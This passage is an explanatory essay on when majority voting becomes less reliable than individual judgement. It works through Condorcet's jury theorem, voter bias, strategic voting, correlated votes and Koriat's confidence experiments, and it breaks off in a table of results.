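The last column gives the same limit as a number of misled people. If everyone outside the informed group either guesses or is misled and always votes for the wrong option, each informed vote cancels one misled vote, so the majority tends to be right only while the informed outnumber the misled. Close to the limit, small changes in competence have a large effect on the majority's accuracy. With 10,001 voters and an informed tenth, accuracy is about 0.86 if the others have a competence of 0.45 and about 0.20 if they have a competence of 0.44.

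An informed minority can therefore offset a weak shared bias, but some of the biases in Caplan's data are strong. About 26 percent of the public gave the economists' answer on gasoline prices, and that figure already includes anyone who was well informed. If 10 percent of the public knew the answer, the other 90 percent had a competence of only about 0.18, and the informed share would have to reach about 39 percent for the correct answer to win a majority. This calculation also assumes that informed voters are always right, but they disagree among themselves on many political questions. If an informed tenth is right only 80 percent of the time, the others need a competence above 0.467 for average competence to exceed one half.

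Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, accepts that an informed minority could decide elections but thinks this rarely happens. In Cato Unbound's *Do Voters Know Enough to Make Good Decisions on Important Issues?* (2013), he argues that ignorance usually has systematic effects, since informed and ignorant voters hold very different views on major economic and social policies even after researchers control for age, race, sex and party. But the two groups could differ this way even if ignorant voters were only guessing. If 80 percent of informed voters favour a policy and ignorant voters split evenly, the groups differ by 30 points. To show that ignorant voters outvote informed ones, Somin needs cases where the ignorant lean the other way by more than the limits in the table.

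### Following parties, groups and advisers

Voters who know little about a question may still know whom to trust on it. In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann defend majorities partly by arguing that such voters can take cues from parties, groups and advisers. Someone who has never read a pensions bill can vote as their union recommends, and will be right 70 percent of the time if the union is.

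Cues raise voters' competence but make their votes less independent, because everyone who follows the same adviser is right or wrong together. If a million voters divide equally among five independent advisers, each right 70 percent of the time, the election is in effect a vote among the five advisers. The majority is then right 84 percent of the time, which is better than any one adviser but far below the near certainty of a million equally competent, independent voters. If each adviser is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time. A defence of voters that relies on cues therefore needs evidence that the advisers are competent, or at least that voters can tell which ones are.

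Brennan doubts that voters choose their advisers for good reasons. He draws on Achen and Bartels to argue that people's party loyalties come from accidents of history, not from any tendency of the party to promote their interests. In his account, typical Democrats support abortion rights because people like them vote Democrat and Democrats support abortion rights.

If he is right, party cues do not reliably raise voters' competence above one half, but they do not necessarily push it below. When two parties take opposite sides on a two-option question, one of them is right. Voters whose loyalty is unrelated to which party is right will be right about half the time over many such questions. Party cues pull average competence below one half if both parties endorse the same popular mistake, or if the party with more followers is usually wrong.

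Somin recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that in the late 1990s many academics dismissed political ignorance by appealing to shortcuts of this kind and to the miracle of aggregation. He says the rise of Donald Trump and similar politicians in Europe has made them less complacent. However, this change in scholars' confidence is evidence about voters only for someone who already thinks that votes for these politicians were mistakes.

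### Varied perspectives and shared errors

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012) that for most political questions the whole group is likely to judge better than any subset of it chosen in advance. Her reason is cognitive diversity, which means differences in how people picture a problem, sort it into categories, look for solutions and predict effects. She takes the idea from the theorists Lu Hong and Scott Page and applies it separately to discussion and to voting.

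In discussion, one person's insight can change everyone's mind. Landemore's example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a single juror holds out against a guilty verdict. As the jurors go through the evidence, each notices something the others have missed, and they eventually acquit unanimously. Similarly, about nine in ten people fail the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, when they work alone, but nearly everyone recognises the right answer once somebody explains it. A group that would have voted for a wrong answer at the start can therefore reach the right one by talking.

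Discussion can prevent the reversal by raising the competence of the people who then vote, but only if somebody finds the right answer and the others recognise it. People can easily recognise the solution to a logic puzzle but not the effects of a tariff, and those who blame high prices on greed may hear the economists' explanation and reject it. Landemore also accepts that millions of people cannot deliberate together, so she proposes that representatives, preferably chosen by lottery, do it for them.

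Her argument about voting relies on errors that offset each other. One voter judges presidential candidates by their competence on social issues and another by their competence on the economy. Because they look at different things, one tends to be right where the other is wrong. When people estimate a quantity, the benefit of such differences is exact. If $x_i$ is one person's estimate, $\bar{x}$ the average estimate and $\theta$ the true value, then

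$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three people guess that foreign aid takes 5, 15 and 40 percent of the federal budget, when the truth is about 1 percent. Their average squared error is about 578 and the variance is about 217, which leaves 361 for the group. The group does better than its average member, but its estimate of 20 percent is still 19 points too high because all three people guessed too high, and averaging cannot remove an error they share.

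In a vote between two options, offsetting errors can make a group below the threshold less accurate, because they keep the share of correct votes closer to average competence. The same effect helps a group above the threshold. Suppose three voters' errors offset so well that either one or two of them are right on every question. If each has a competence of 0.6, two are right 80 percent of the time, so majority accuracy is 0.80, compared with 0.648 for independent voters. If each has a competence of 0.4, two are right only 20 percent of the time, and accuracy is 0.20 instead of 0.352. Diversity of this kind does not help a below-chance electorate unless it also raises average competence.

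Brennan objects that the evidence of systematic error is also evidence against diversity. In a reply to Landemore that the economist Arnold Kling quotes, he argues that if citizens are systematically mistaken, their errors are not random, so the miracle of aggregation does not occur. He also argues that if their average competence is below one half, the jury theorem counts against democracy, and that Hong and Page's results do not apply because citizens "share the same incorrect model of the world". In *Is Democracy Going Out of Fashion?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016), he adds that Page himself requires people to have fairly sophisticated ways of predicting what policies will do, and warns that crowds choose badly when they share a bias or defer to charismatic people. Brennan also points out that an argument for many voters is not an argument for including everyone, since nothing in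 Hong and Page's work shows that 200 million voters do better than 195 million.

Landemore had already conceded that her account is no more immune to systematic bias than the jury theorem is. If citizens share racist prejudices or the economic biases that Caplan describes, she writes, majority rule will amplify them. She replies that the worst case requires people to be both inaccurate and alike in how they think, which she considers implausible for minimally sophisticated voters in a liberal society that encourages dissent. She adds that opinion researchers measure individual ability but not diversity, so they have shown at most one of these two conditions.

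That second point is stronger for discussion than for voting. How a group will reason together depends on the variety of ideas within it, which a survey of factual knowledge may miss. But in a large two-option vote among independent voters, only average competence matters, and when researchers know the right answer, they can estimate average competence from the share of people who give it. People who reach the same wrong answer for different reasons still cast the same wrong vote. Equality by Lot's *Epistemic Democracy and Sortition*, a favourable review of Landemore's later book on the subject, lists better-than-random average judgement among the book's assumptions. For voters who have not deliberated, the argument therefore depends on an assumption that Brennan disputes.

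Later exchanges have narrowed the disagreement. Somin (2016), in *Why Political Ignorance Undermines the Wisdom of the Many*, grants that diversity could improve decisions but thinks no real democracy is likely to meet Landemore's conditions, given widespread ignorance and the size and complexity of modern government. *Analytical Democratic Theory*, a reply to Brennan, Caplan and Somin, defends the limited claim that individual biases need not ruin group problem-solving under the right conditions, and calls for research on which group structures succeed. Landemore, in *Response to Brennan*, notes that Brennan still considers democracy the best regime available and accepts a role for deliberation among randomly selected citizens. The Nation (2026) quotes her as writing that "electoral democracy is beyond repair" and that citizens should rule directly, so her case for the wisdom of the many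 is now a poor defence of existing electorates.

### Voting against a misleading signal

The arguments so far assume that people vote for whichever option they believe is right. Game theorists ask what voters would do if they also considered how reliable their own private information, or signal, was. A signal known to be wrong 60 percent of the time is as useful as one that is right 60 percent of the time, because a voter can do the opposite of what it suggests. The best system of weighted voting uses votes that are usually wrong in the same way. Romaniega Sancho cites the result that each independent vote should ideally have a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the voter's competence. The weight is about 0.41 at a competence of 0.6 and −0.41 at 0.4, and a negative weight counts the vote for the other side.

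This line of work began as a problem for the jury theorem. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that voters who all want the right answer may have reason not to vote for the option their own signal supports. Sincere voting by everyone therefore need not be a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their behaviour alone. *Commitee decisions* explains that a vote matters only if it is pivotal, which under majority rule means that the others have split evenly. A rational voter should therefore vote as if the others had split evenly, and such a split may itself be evidence about which option is right.

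Suppose three jurors decide by majority vote whether to convict a defendant who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror independently gets an impression of guilt 90 percent of the time if the defendant is guilty and 40 percent if innocent. A juror deciding alone should follow that impression. But if all three do so, the first juror's vote matters only when the other two disagree with each other, which happens 18 percent of the time with a guilty defendant and 48 percent with an innocent one. In those cases, the defendant is slightly more likely to be innocent, with a probability of 0.54, even if the first juror has an impression of guilt. If that juror always votes to acquit and the others follow their impressions, the jury's accuracy rises from 0.81 to 0.825.

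Acharya and Meirowitz (2017), in *Sincere voting in large elections*, reversed Austen-Smith and Banks's finding for large electorates by adding voters whose signals favour neither option. This dispute matters less for below-chance voters, because sincere voters in these models choose the option that looks better given everything they know. A sincere voter who knew that their signal was usually wrong would already vote against it.

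McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that strategic voting need not damage the theorem. His argument applies to voters who have different information but the same aim, and it is short:

1. Give each voter a plan that fixes how to vote after each signal they might receive. The plan may include voting at random with chosen probabilities. Let $V(\sigma)$ be majority accuracy when the voters follow a set of plans $\sigma$.
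2. With finitely many voters, signals and options, some set of plans $\sigma^*$ gives the highest accuracy that any set can give.
3. Suppose one voter could do better by leaving $\sigma^*$ while the others kept to it. Since all of them want only the right answer, that voter's gain would be a rise in majority accuracy. But accuracy is already as high as it can be, so no voter can gain, and $\sigma^*$ is a Nash equilibrium.
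4. Accuracy under $\sigma^*$ is at least as high as under sincere voting. If sincere voting makes accuracy tend to 1 as the group grows, accuracy under $\sigma^*$ must tend to 1 as well.

The same reasoning applies to signals that mislead. If every signal is right with probability $p$ whichever option is correct, one available set of plans has everyone vote against their signal, so

$$V(\sigma^*)\ge\max\{P(n,p),\,P(n,1-p)\}$$

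For 101 voters whose independent signals are right 40 percent of the time, the best equilibrium has an accuracy of at least 0.979, whereas following the signals gives 0.021. A best equilibrium exists even when the signals are not independent. Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, apply McLennan's result to juries whose information is dependent in any way. But dependence can limit the best equilibrium's accuracy. If all 101 voters receive the same signal and it is right 40 percent of the time, their accuracy cannot exceed 0.60.

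McLennan's theorem establishes that a good equilibrium exists, but voters may fail to find it. In the three-juror example, one juror should ignore their impression, but if all three did, they would acquit everyone and be right half the time. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lecture 3*, remarks that voters would have to be "hyper-rational" to draw such inferences from being pivotal. The assumption of a common aim is also demanding. Voters with different values have different aims, and so do Caplan's voters, who value the comfort of a belief as well as the result. Such a voter might suspect that a belief is false and still vote for it, since one vote almost never decides an election.

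Voters also have to know how their signals relate to the truth, not just that people tend to lean one way. Suppose voters' signals favour protectionism 70 percent of the time when it is right and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong. When it is wrong, each sincere voter has a competence of 0.4, and about 60 percent will vote for it anyway. An electorate that knew these figures could correct for the lean by having a fifth of its members vote for free trade whatever their signals. Protectionism would then get 56 percent of the vote when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong, so the majority would be right in both cases. But if the signals favoured protectionism 60 percent of the time whether or not it was right, they would contain no information for a voting plan to use.

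If voters want only the right answer and can coordinate, a reversal can last only while they do not know that their signals mislead them. They can easily remain unaware, because people who come to think their opinion about trade is probably wrong begin to give it up, so those who still hold a false opinion mostly trust it. They may admit that voters are often misled without suspecting that they themselves are misled on this question. To find out, they would need a check that does not depend on the opinion itself, such as a record of how earlier decisions turned out.

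## The view that it depends on the question

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann hold that people are competent or incompetent only at particular kinds of question, so the same electorate can be well above the threshold on some and well below it on others. On this view, the reversal threatens only some of a country's decisions. They reject the assumption that each voter has one level of competence for politics as a whole. Caplan and the defenders of majorities often write as if this were true, though they disagree about how competent voters are.

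### Competence at a class of questions

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, gives the example of a judge who is usually right across all criminal cases but usually wrong in those where an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer. Each rate of correct verdicts holds only for its own class of cases, so neither is the judge's true competence.

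A critic could collect any voter's mistakes to define a class of questions on which that voter is nearly always wrong. A list of questions that voters got wrong is therefore weak evidence until we know how the questions were chosen. The survey that Caplan used covered only the American economy in 1996, and one about schools or road safety might have produced different results.

Dietrich expects competence to exceed one half in any natural class, such as all the cases that come before a court. He adds that people who notice they are usually wrong can reverse their judgments, but this helps only those who notice, as with voters who receive a misleading signal.

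### Why a secret ballot does not make voters independent

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists cannot communicate, so no answer influences another. But they have all seen the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they all rely on the same mistaken assumptions about how financial risks are related. Bad weather could also impair all their judgments by giving the whole panel headaches. Someone who learns that one economist was wrong has reason to suspect that the shared evidence was misleading, and therefore that the others were wrong too.

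A common cause is anything that affects two or more votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, such as a witness report; shared ways of thinking, such as a common language, method or hypothesis; and shared conditions, such as noise or heat. A private cause, such as one juror sleeping badly, affects a single vote. A secret ballot prevents votes from influencing each other but does not remove common causes.

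The correct answer can itself be a common cause of whether jurors are right. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, one juror being right is evidence that the defendant is guilty, which makes it more likely that the next juror is right too.

Suppose half of the questions put to the economists are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are hard, with a competence of 0.49. Before anyone knows which kind of question has come up, each economist has a 74 percent chance of being right. If one economist is wrong, the question is almost certainly hard, and the next economist's chance of being right drops to about 50 percent. But if everyone already knew the question was hard, the next economist's chance would be 49 percent whether or not the first was wrong.

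The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this pattern into a general principle. When events are correlated but do not affect each other, they have common causes, and the correlation disappears once we hold those causes fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann apply the principle to votes. Let $x$ stand for all the relevant facts about a question, meaning which option is correct and every common cause of the votes, and let $R_i$ be the event that voter $i$ is right. Conditional independence requires $R_1, R_2, \dots$ to be independent for each value of $x$. A voter's competence on the question is then

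$$p_x=P(R_i\mid x)$$

The only randomness left comes from private causes, such as whether a particular voter was paying attention.

This also changes the argument about public discussion. Some theorists worried that discussion would undermine the jury theorem by making voters depend on each other. Waldron replied that being persuaded by someone's argument is different from voting a certain way because they do. Dietrich and Spiekermann agree but point out that his reply protects only conditional independence. An argument everyone has heard is another common cause, and it still correlates the votes of people who have weighed it for themselves. Once we include it in $x$, the remaining issue is whether the discussion raised or lowered competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion should usually raise competence, but it can also spread misleading evidence or give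 influence to bad opinion leaders.

### Dietrich's dilemma

The classical theorem requires both independence and competence above one half. Dietrich objects that the facts we must hold fixed to secure independence make it implausible that competence always exceeds one half. In their handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann compare three choices of what to hold fixed.

| What we hold fixed | Are voters independent? | Is competence always above one half? |
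|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Implausible | Plausible |
| Which option is correct | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct option and all common causes | Plausible | Implausible |

If we hold nothing fixed, we average over easy and hard questions. The economists' competence is then 0.74, but their errors are correlated. If we hold all the common causes fixed, the correlation disappears, but their competence is 0.49 on half of the questions. An argument that large majorities are infallible is invalid if it combines the competence from the first approach with the independence from the second.

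Someone who applies the theorem to a single vote also usually cannot tell whether competence exceeds one half. If the evidence strongly suggests one option, nearly everyone will choose it, so competence is close to either one or zero, depending on whether that option is correct. One would have to know the correct answer already to tell which.

In the extreme case where all the evidence is public and everyone draws the same conclusion from it, extra voters do not change the majority's accuracy. Once the evidence is fixed, no randomness remains, so every voter's competence is exactly one or exactly zero.

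The conflict comes from the kinds of question people face, not from logic. It would disappear if each new voter brought independent evidence that usually pointed to the truth, as when many doctors each run a separate test for the same virus. Even then, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, something in the patient's body might interfere with every test. Political questions usually come with limited evidence, so additional voters bring new interpretations more often than new facts.

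### The competence-sensitive theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by keeping conditional independence and weakening the premise that competence exceeds one half on every question. They assume only a tendency to competence, meaning that for any amount $\varepsilon$, competence is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ at least as often as it is $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4. As in the classical theorem, all voters have the same competence on any given question.

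From these premises they prove that majority accuracy, averaged over all questions, never falls as the group grows (by two voters at a time, to avoid ties). But it approaches a limit that is usually below one:

$$P\!\left(p_x>\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\,P\!\left(p_x=\tfrac12\right)$$

The probability that a huge electorate is right equals the probability that the facts favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral. The facts mislead if they make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If the facts favour the truth on 70 percent of questions, are neutral on 10 percent and mislead on 20 percent, a huge electorate will be right 75 percent of the time.

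Now suppose that voters have a competence of 0.6 on 80 percent of questions and 0.4 on the other 20 percent.

| Number of voters | Accuracy where competence is 0.6 | Accuracy where competence is 0.4 | Accuracy over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.589 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 | 0.652 |
| 51 | 0.926 | 0.074 | 0.756 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.787 |
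| 1,001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 0.800 |

A single voter is right 56 percent of the time, and a very large electorate is right 80 percent of the time. Under the classical theorem, 1,001 fully independent voters with a competence of 0.56 would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. On the misleading fifth of questions, the large electorate is almost always wrong, while a single voter is right 40 percent of the time.

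The theorem gives every question equal weight, which can hide the harm this pattern does. Suppose that a mistake does one unit of harm on an ordinary question and $c$ units on a misleading one. A single voter's expected harm per question is $0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6\,c$, or $0.32+0.12c$, and a huge electorate's is $0.2c$. The electorate is right far more often, but its expected harm is greater than the single voter's if $c$ is greater than 4. Condorcet's warning that prejudices may concern very important matters is therefore still relevant even if misleading questions are rare.

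The table also shows why accuracy rises with size. Take two mirror-image levels of competence, $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, which occur with probabilities $a$ and $b$. Because accuracy at the lower level is one minus accuracy at the higher level, together they contribute

$$a\,P\!\left(n,\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)+b\left[1-P\!\left(n,\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)\right]=b+(a-b)\,P\!\left(n,\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)$$

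By the classical theorem, $P(n,\tfrac12+\varepsilon)$ rises with $n$, so the whole expression rises if $a$ is greater than $b$. In the example, the expression equals $0.2+0.6\,P(n,0.6)$. If the lower competence level were more common, enlarging the group would always reduce accuracy. The reversal would then apply to the electorate's overall accuracy across questions as well as to single questions.

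The premise fails for the economists who face easy and hard questions in equal proportion, because their competence is sometimes 0.49 but never 0.51. A single economist is right 74 percent of the time, while a majority of 1,001 is right about 63 percent of the time. The majority's accuracy falls towards 50 percent as the panel grows, because it becomes more likely to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. High average competence across questions therefore does not guarantee an accurate majority.

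A majority can also be accurate when its voters' average competence across questions is low. Voters with a competence of 0.51 on 60 percent of questions and 0.05 on the rest are right only about a third of the time, but the majority in a huge electorate of such voters is right on 60 percent of questions. In a large electorate, the voters' average competence on a question still decides the result on that question, so the majority's accuracy over many questions depends on the share of them on which that average exceeds one half.

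Dietrich and Spiekermann argue for the tendency to competence but do not measure it. They reason that good economists find most economic problems easy and few difficult. This is plausible for experts, and perhaps for voters across every question they could be asked. It is less clearly true of the questions that reach a ballot, because a question that nearly everyone finds easy may never become a political dispute.

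Caplan's survey gives a rough idea of what share of questions might be misleading. If the economists were right and votes had followed the public's leanings, a national majority would have been right on ten of the 17 questions with opposite answers, or about 59 percent. That is better than a coin toss, but the sample is small and covers only one field.

### When voters copy each other

Holding common causes fixed makes votes independent only if the votes do not influence each other directly. Suppose instead that every voter copies the same newspaper. The majority is right exactly when the newspaper is, however many people vote. If the newspaper is right 40 percent of the time, so is the majority, while a majority of 101 independent voters with the same competence would be right 2 percent of the time. If the newspaper is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is too, instead of 98 percent.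 Copying removes both the benefit of adding voters when competence is above the threshold and the harm of adding them when it is below.

Even if voters' competence depends on the question, relying on shared sources can still lead them astray. In *Persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund warn of a "common mode failure", in which voters all rely on the same misleading information and do systematically worse than chance.

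Even a small amount of copying can matter. In a model that Philip Boland and colleagues developed in 1989, each voter first forms an independent judgment with competence $p$, then either adopts an opinion leader's view, with probability $f$, or keeps their own. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if they ignore the leader and their own judgment is correct, which happens with probability $(1-f)p$. A large majority can overrule a mistaken leader only if this exceeds one half, so

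$$f<1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

as the handbook chapter reports. With a competence of 0.6, the limit is one in six. With a competence of 0.51, it is about one in fifty. Above the limit, a large majority simply repeats the leader's opinion. Defenders of majorities who rely on voters being only slightly better than chance therefore need them to be almost free of such influence.

When voters are less accurate than chance, the same limit works in their favour. If their own competence is 0.4 and they follow the leader less than one time in six, the majority of a large group is almost always wrong, even when the leader is right. If they follow the leader more often than that, the majority is right whenever the leader is. A leader who is right 40 percent of the time would then raise the majority's accuracy from near zero to about 40 percent.

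Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, study influence that builds up over a long campaign. Their voters begin with no reliable information. A few committed leaders never change their minds, some backing the correct option and some the wrong one. At each step, a randomly chosen voter consults a leader or another voter and either copies that person's current choice or adopts the opposite. The vote takes place after many such steps.

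When voters only copy, the share of correct votes in a large electorate never settles at one value. In the long run, the share follows a beta distribution, a probability curve between zero and one, whose two parameters are the numbers of leaders on each side. The table applies this result to five leaders.

| | Three leaders right, two wrong | Two leaders right, three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A single voter | 0.60 | 0.40 |
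| Large majority, voters consult only leaders | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| Large majority, voters also consult each other | 0.69 | 0.31 |

When more leaders back the correct option, the majority is still more accurate than a single voter, but much less accurate than it would be if voters ignored each other. Braha and de Aguiar prove that both comparisons also hold in small electorates with an odd number of voters, as long as voters copy more often than they oppose. The two options are interchangeable in the model, so both comparisons reverse if more leaders back the wrong option. The majority is then less accurate than a single voter, but more accurate than it would be if voters ignored each other, in which case it would be wrong almost every time.

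If voters sometimes adopt the opposite of what they hear, however rarely, majority accuracy instead tends to one half as the electorate grows and the number of leaders stays the same. Voters mostly meet other voters, and contrarian responses move opinion back towards an even split whichever side is ahead. The few leaders have too little influence to prevent this, so neither the jury theorem's conclusion nor its reversal holds in a large enough electorate.

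The pattern of connections between voters also affects the majority's accuracy. Braha and de Aguiar simulated 501 voters with about eight connections each, in settings where the leaders favoured the correct option. Networks with a few highly connected people produced more strongly correlated votes and less accurate majorities than random networks did. When voters were arranged in a ring and consulted only their near neighbours, their votes were less correlated and the majority was more accurate. If the leaders had favoured the wrong option, the order would have reversed, and the highly connected people would have made the majority less reliably wrong.

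These voters have no evidence and never give reasons, so the model isolates the effect of imitation and cannot show how accurate real campaigns make people. But it does show that competence below one half is not enough to predict that the majority will almost certainly be wrong. Anyone who predicts this of a real electorate also needs evidence that its members err largely independently once we allow for what they share.

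### Whether the theorem applies to democracies at all

David Estlund (2009) is more sceptical, arguing in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that there are "fatal obstacles" to applying the jury theorem to democracy. Many political choices involve more than two options, and when only two remain, neither may be the best of the original options. Voters must also beat chance by a meaningful margin, and nobody has shown what margin we may assume. If a thousand people are each right 50.00000001 percent of the time, they are hardly better as a group than a coin flip.

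He also doubts that voters beat chance. He writes that people have systematic views, and if the system is bad they can "easily" be wrong all the time. In a systematically racist or sexist society, it would not be surprising if political decisions about race or sex were worse than coin flips.

Estlund directs these objections at people who use the theorem to defend democracy, but most apply equally to people who use the reversal to attack it. A critic also has to reduce a complicated choice to two options and show that voter competence is far enough below one half to matter. Bias about race and sex is a reason to expect bad decisions on those subjects, but not on every subject put to a vote.

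Another of his objections, the disjunction problem, concerns how a ballot divides up the options. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate it with a choice between a road bridge and a footbridge. The ballot could instead offer one exact design, a two-lane road bridge with plants and no street lights, against every other bridge. Even if that design were the best, few voters would recognise that it was, so their competence could fall below one half without any change in what they knew about bridges.

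They reply that the objection is overstated because it applies only when one option is much more specific than the other and the specific option is correct. Suppose the exact design is best in 5 percent of such choices, and each voter recognises it 20 percent of the time when it is best and rejects it 95 percent of the time when it is not. Each voter is then right about 91 percent of the time. The majority in a large group is right 95 percent of the time, but it almost never chooses the exact design when that design is best.

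The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that critics in general mostly attack Condorcet's original version, and that their objections are often weaker against later theorems. List and Goodin's result covers more than two options, and the competence-sensitive theorem allows voters to be badly wrong on some questions. People can apply the latter without knowing voters' exact competence, since its premise only compares how often high and low levels occur.

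This reply answers the charge that jury theorems must make large electorates infallible. It answers Estlund's doubts about bias less well, because to assume a tendency to competence is to assume that bias does not dominate. The theorem can apply to a society that is prejudiced about a fifth of its questions, but its premise would be false if prejudice affected most of them.

Estlund would rather base democracy's claim to make good decisions on public discussion. His model is the jury trial, whose verdicts have authority even when they are mistaken, because the procedure tends to find the truth. On his account, democracy has to do better than chance in a way that people with a wide range of views can accept, but it does not have to be highly accurate. He therefore does not need the jury theorem, but he does need some reason to think that discussion corrects more shared errors than it spreads.

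## Whether anyone can tell when a majority is below the threshold

Caplan, the defenders of majorities, and Dietrich and Spiekermann disagree about how competent voters are and whether anyone can find out. Caplan grades the public's answers against those of economists. Many defenders presume that voters do better than chance until a critic shows otherwise. Dietrich and Spiekermann think we usually have to know the correct answer to a question before we can tell whether voters were likely to find it.

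Estlund made a similar objection in 1993. Hawthorne's *Voting in Search of the Public Good* quotes Estlund's argument that nobody can establish voters' competence without "independent public knowledge of the answer key", which is what the vote was supposed to reveal. Hawthorne replies that the theorem holds whether or not anyone knows how competent voters are. That is true, but a citizen deciding whether to trust a result still needs to know whether the voters are above or below the threshold. Several researchers have therefore looked for signs of competence that can be checked without knowing the answers.

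### What the size of a majority reveals

The jury theorem is normally used to predict a result from voters' competence, but Goodin and Estlund use it to infer competence from the result. In a large electorate of independent and equally competent voters, the share of correct votes is close to each voter's competence. If 60 percent choose one option and 40 percent the other, competence is about 0.60 if the winner is correct and about 0.40 if it is not. With more than two options, the result can leave more possibilities. If four options receive 40, 30, 15 and 15 percent, competence is about 0.40, 0.30 or 0.15, depending on which option is correct.

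Goodin and Estlund suggest choosing between the two figures by asking which is more believable for that subject. Someone who applies a principle of charity presumes that others are more likely to be right than wrong, unless there is special reason to doubt them. After a vote of 70 to 30, that person will find a competence of 0.30 hard to believe and will trust the winner. After a vote of 50.1 to 49.9, the choice is between 0.501 and 0.499, and the principle gives little reason to prefer either. Yet in a large enough electorate, that small difference determines whether the majority is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong.

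How much charity helps depends on what one believed before the vote. Let $f(p)$ measure how plausible each level of competence seemed for this kind of question, and suppose that the two options were equally likely to be correct. If the winner receives a share $v$ of a large vote, then by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

$$\frac{P(\text{winner correct})}{P(\text{winner wrong})}=\frac{f(v)}{f(1-v)}$$

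If plausibility rises in proportion to competence, a winner with 60 percent of the vote is correct with probability 0.60, and a winner with 90 percent is correct with probability 0.90. If high and low competence seem equally plausible, the winner is correct with probability one half, however large the majority. If a competence of 0.3 seems twice as plausible as 0.7 on some subject, the winner of a 70 to 30 vote is probably wrong.

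Goodin and Estlund accept that where there are grounds to suspect bias, a larger majority may deserve more suspicion than a smaller one. Their method narrows voter competence to two possible figures, but choosing between them takes evidence from outside the vote. In Caplan's survey, for example, the public split about 74 to 26 on gasoline prices, and charitably assuming that voters were more likely to be right than wrong would favour the answer that nearly nine in ten economists rejected.

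Some results suggest that voters did not judge independently. Goodin and Estlund imagine a racially charged vote that splits 90 to 10 in an electorate that is 90 percent white and 10 percent black. If people voted along racial lines, the result reflects the size of the two groups rather than their competence. Their real example is the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of 1964, which authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use military force in Vietnam and passed the Senate by about 98 to 2. Goodin and Estlund find it incredible that politicians could be right 98 percent of the time on almost any subject, and just as incredible that they could be right only 2 percent of the time. They conclude that the senators all relied on the same biased source, Johnson's fabrications.

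A near-unanimous vote is good evidence of a shared source, but it does not show whether that source was accurate. Senators who had all read a true report would have voted just as uniformly. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's framework, which holds the false reports fixed, a competence of 0.02 is unsurprising because almost any senator who believed those reports would vote the wrong way.

Hawthorne asks how far a result should change the mind of someone who voted for the losing side. For independent voters who all have competence $r$, a lead of $k$ votes multiplies the odds that the winner is correct by

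$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{k}$$

The strength of the evidence from a vote depends on the winner's lead in votes, not its percentage. In one of Hawthorne's examples, a voter gives a proposal a 5 percent chance of being the better option but is confident that average competence is at least 0.55. The proposal then wins by 519 votes to 481. At a competence of 0.55, a lead of 38 votes multiplies the odds that the proposal is better by about 2,050, so the voter should now be 99 percent sure that it is.

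Nearly all of that change comes from the voter's confidence that competence is above one half. If the voter instead thinks there is a 30 percent chance that competence is 0.45, the same result raises their belief in the proposal from 5 percent to only 11 percent, and a larger lead would not raise it further.

### Confidence follows consensus

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, has found that people often feel confident on questions where a majority is below the threshold, so we can't reliably identify these questions by looking for low confidence.

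For *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat gave students two-choice questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. He then paired the students on paper, without any contact between them, and took the more confident member's answer to each question. This worked well when the questions were typical of their subject. In a visual task, the more confident answer was right 69.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for the better member of each pair. Taking the more confident answer also improved accuracy when students compared the areas and populations of randomly paired European countries.

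He then used sets of questions that included many that most people get wrong. Some students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, others judged which of two shapes was larger, and others answered general-knowledge questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Member who was more accurate overall | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
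| Lines, most people right | 81.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |
| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1 | 19.2 | 26.5 |

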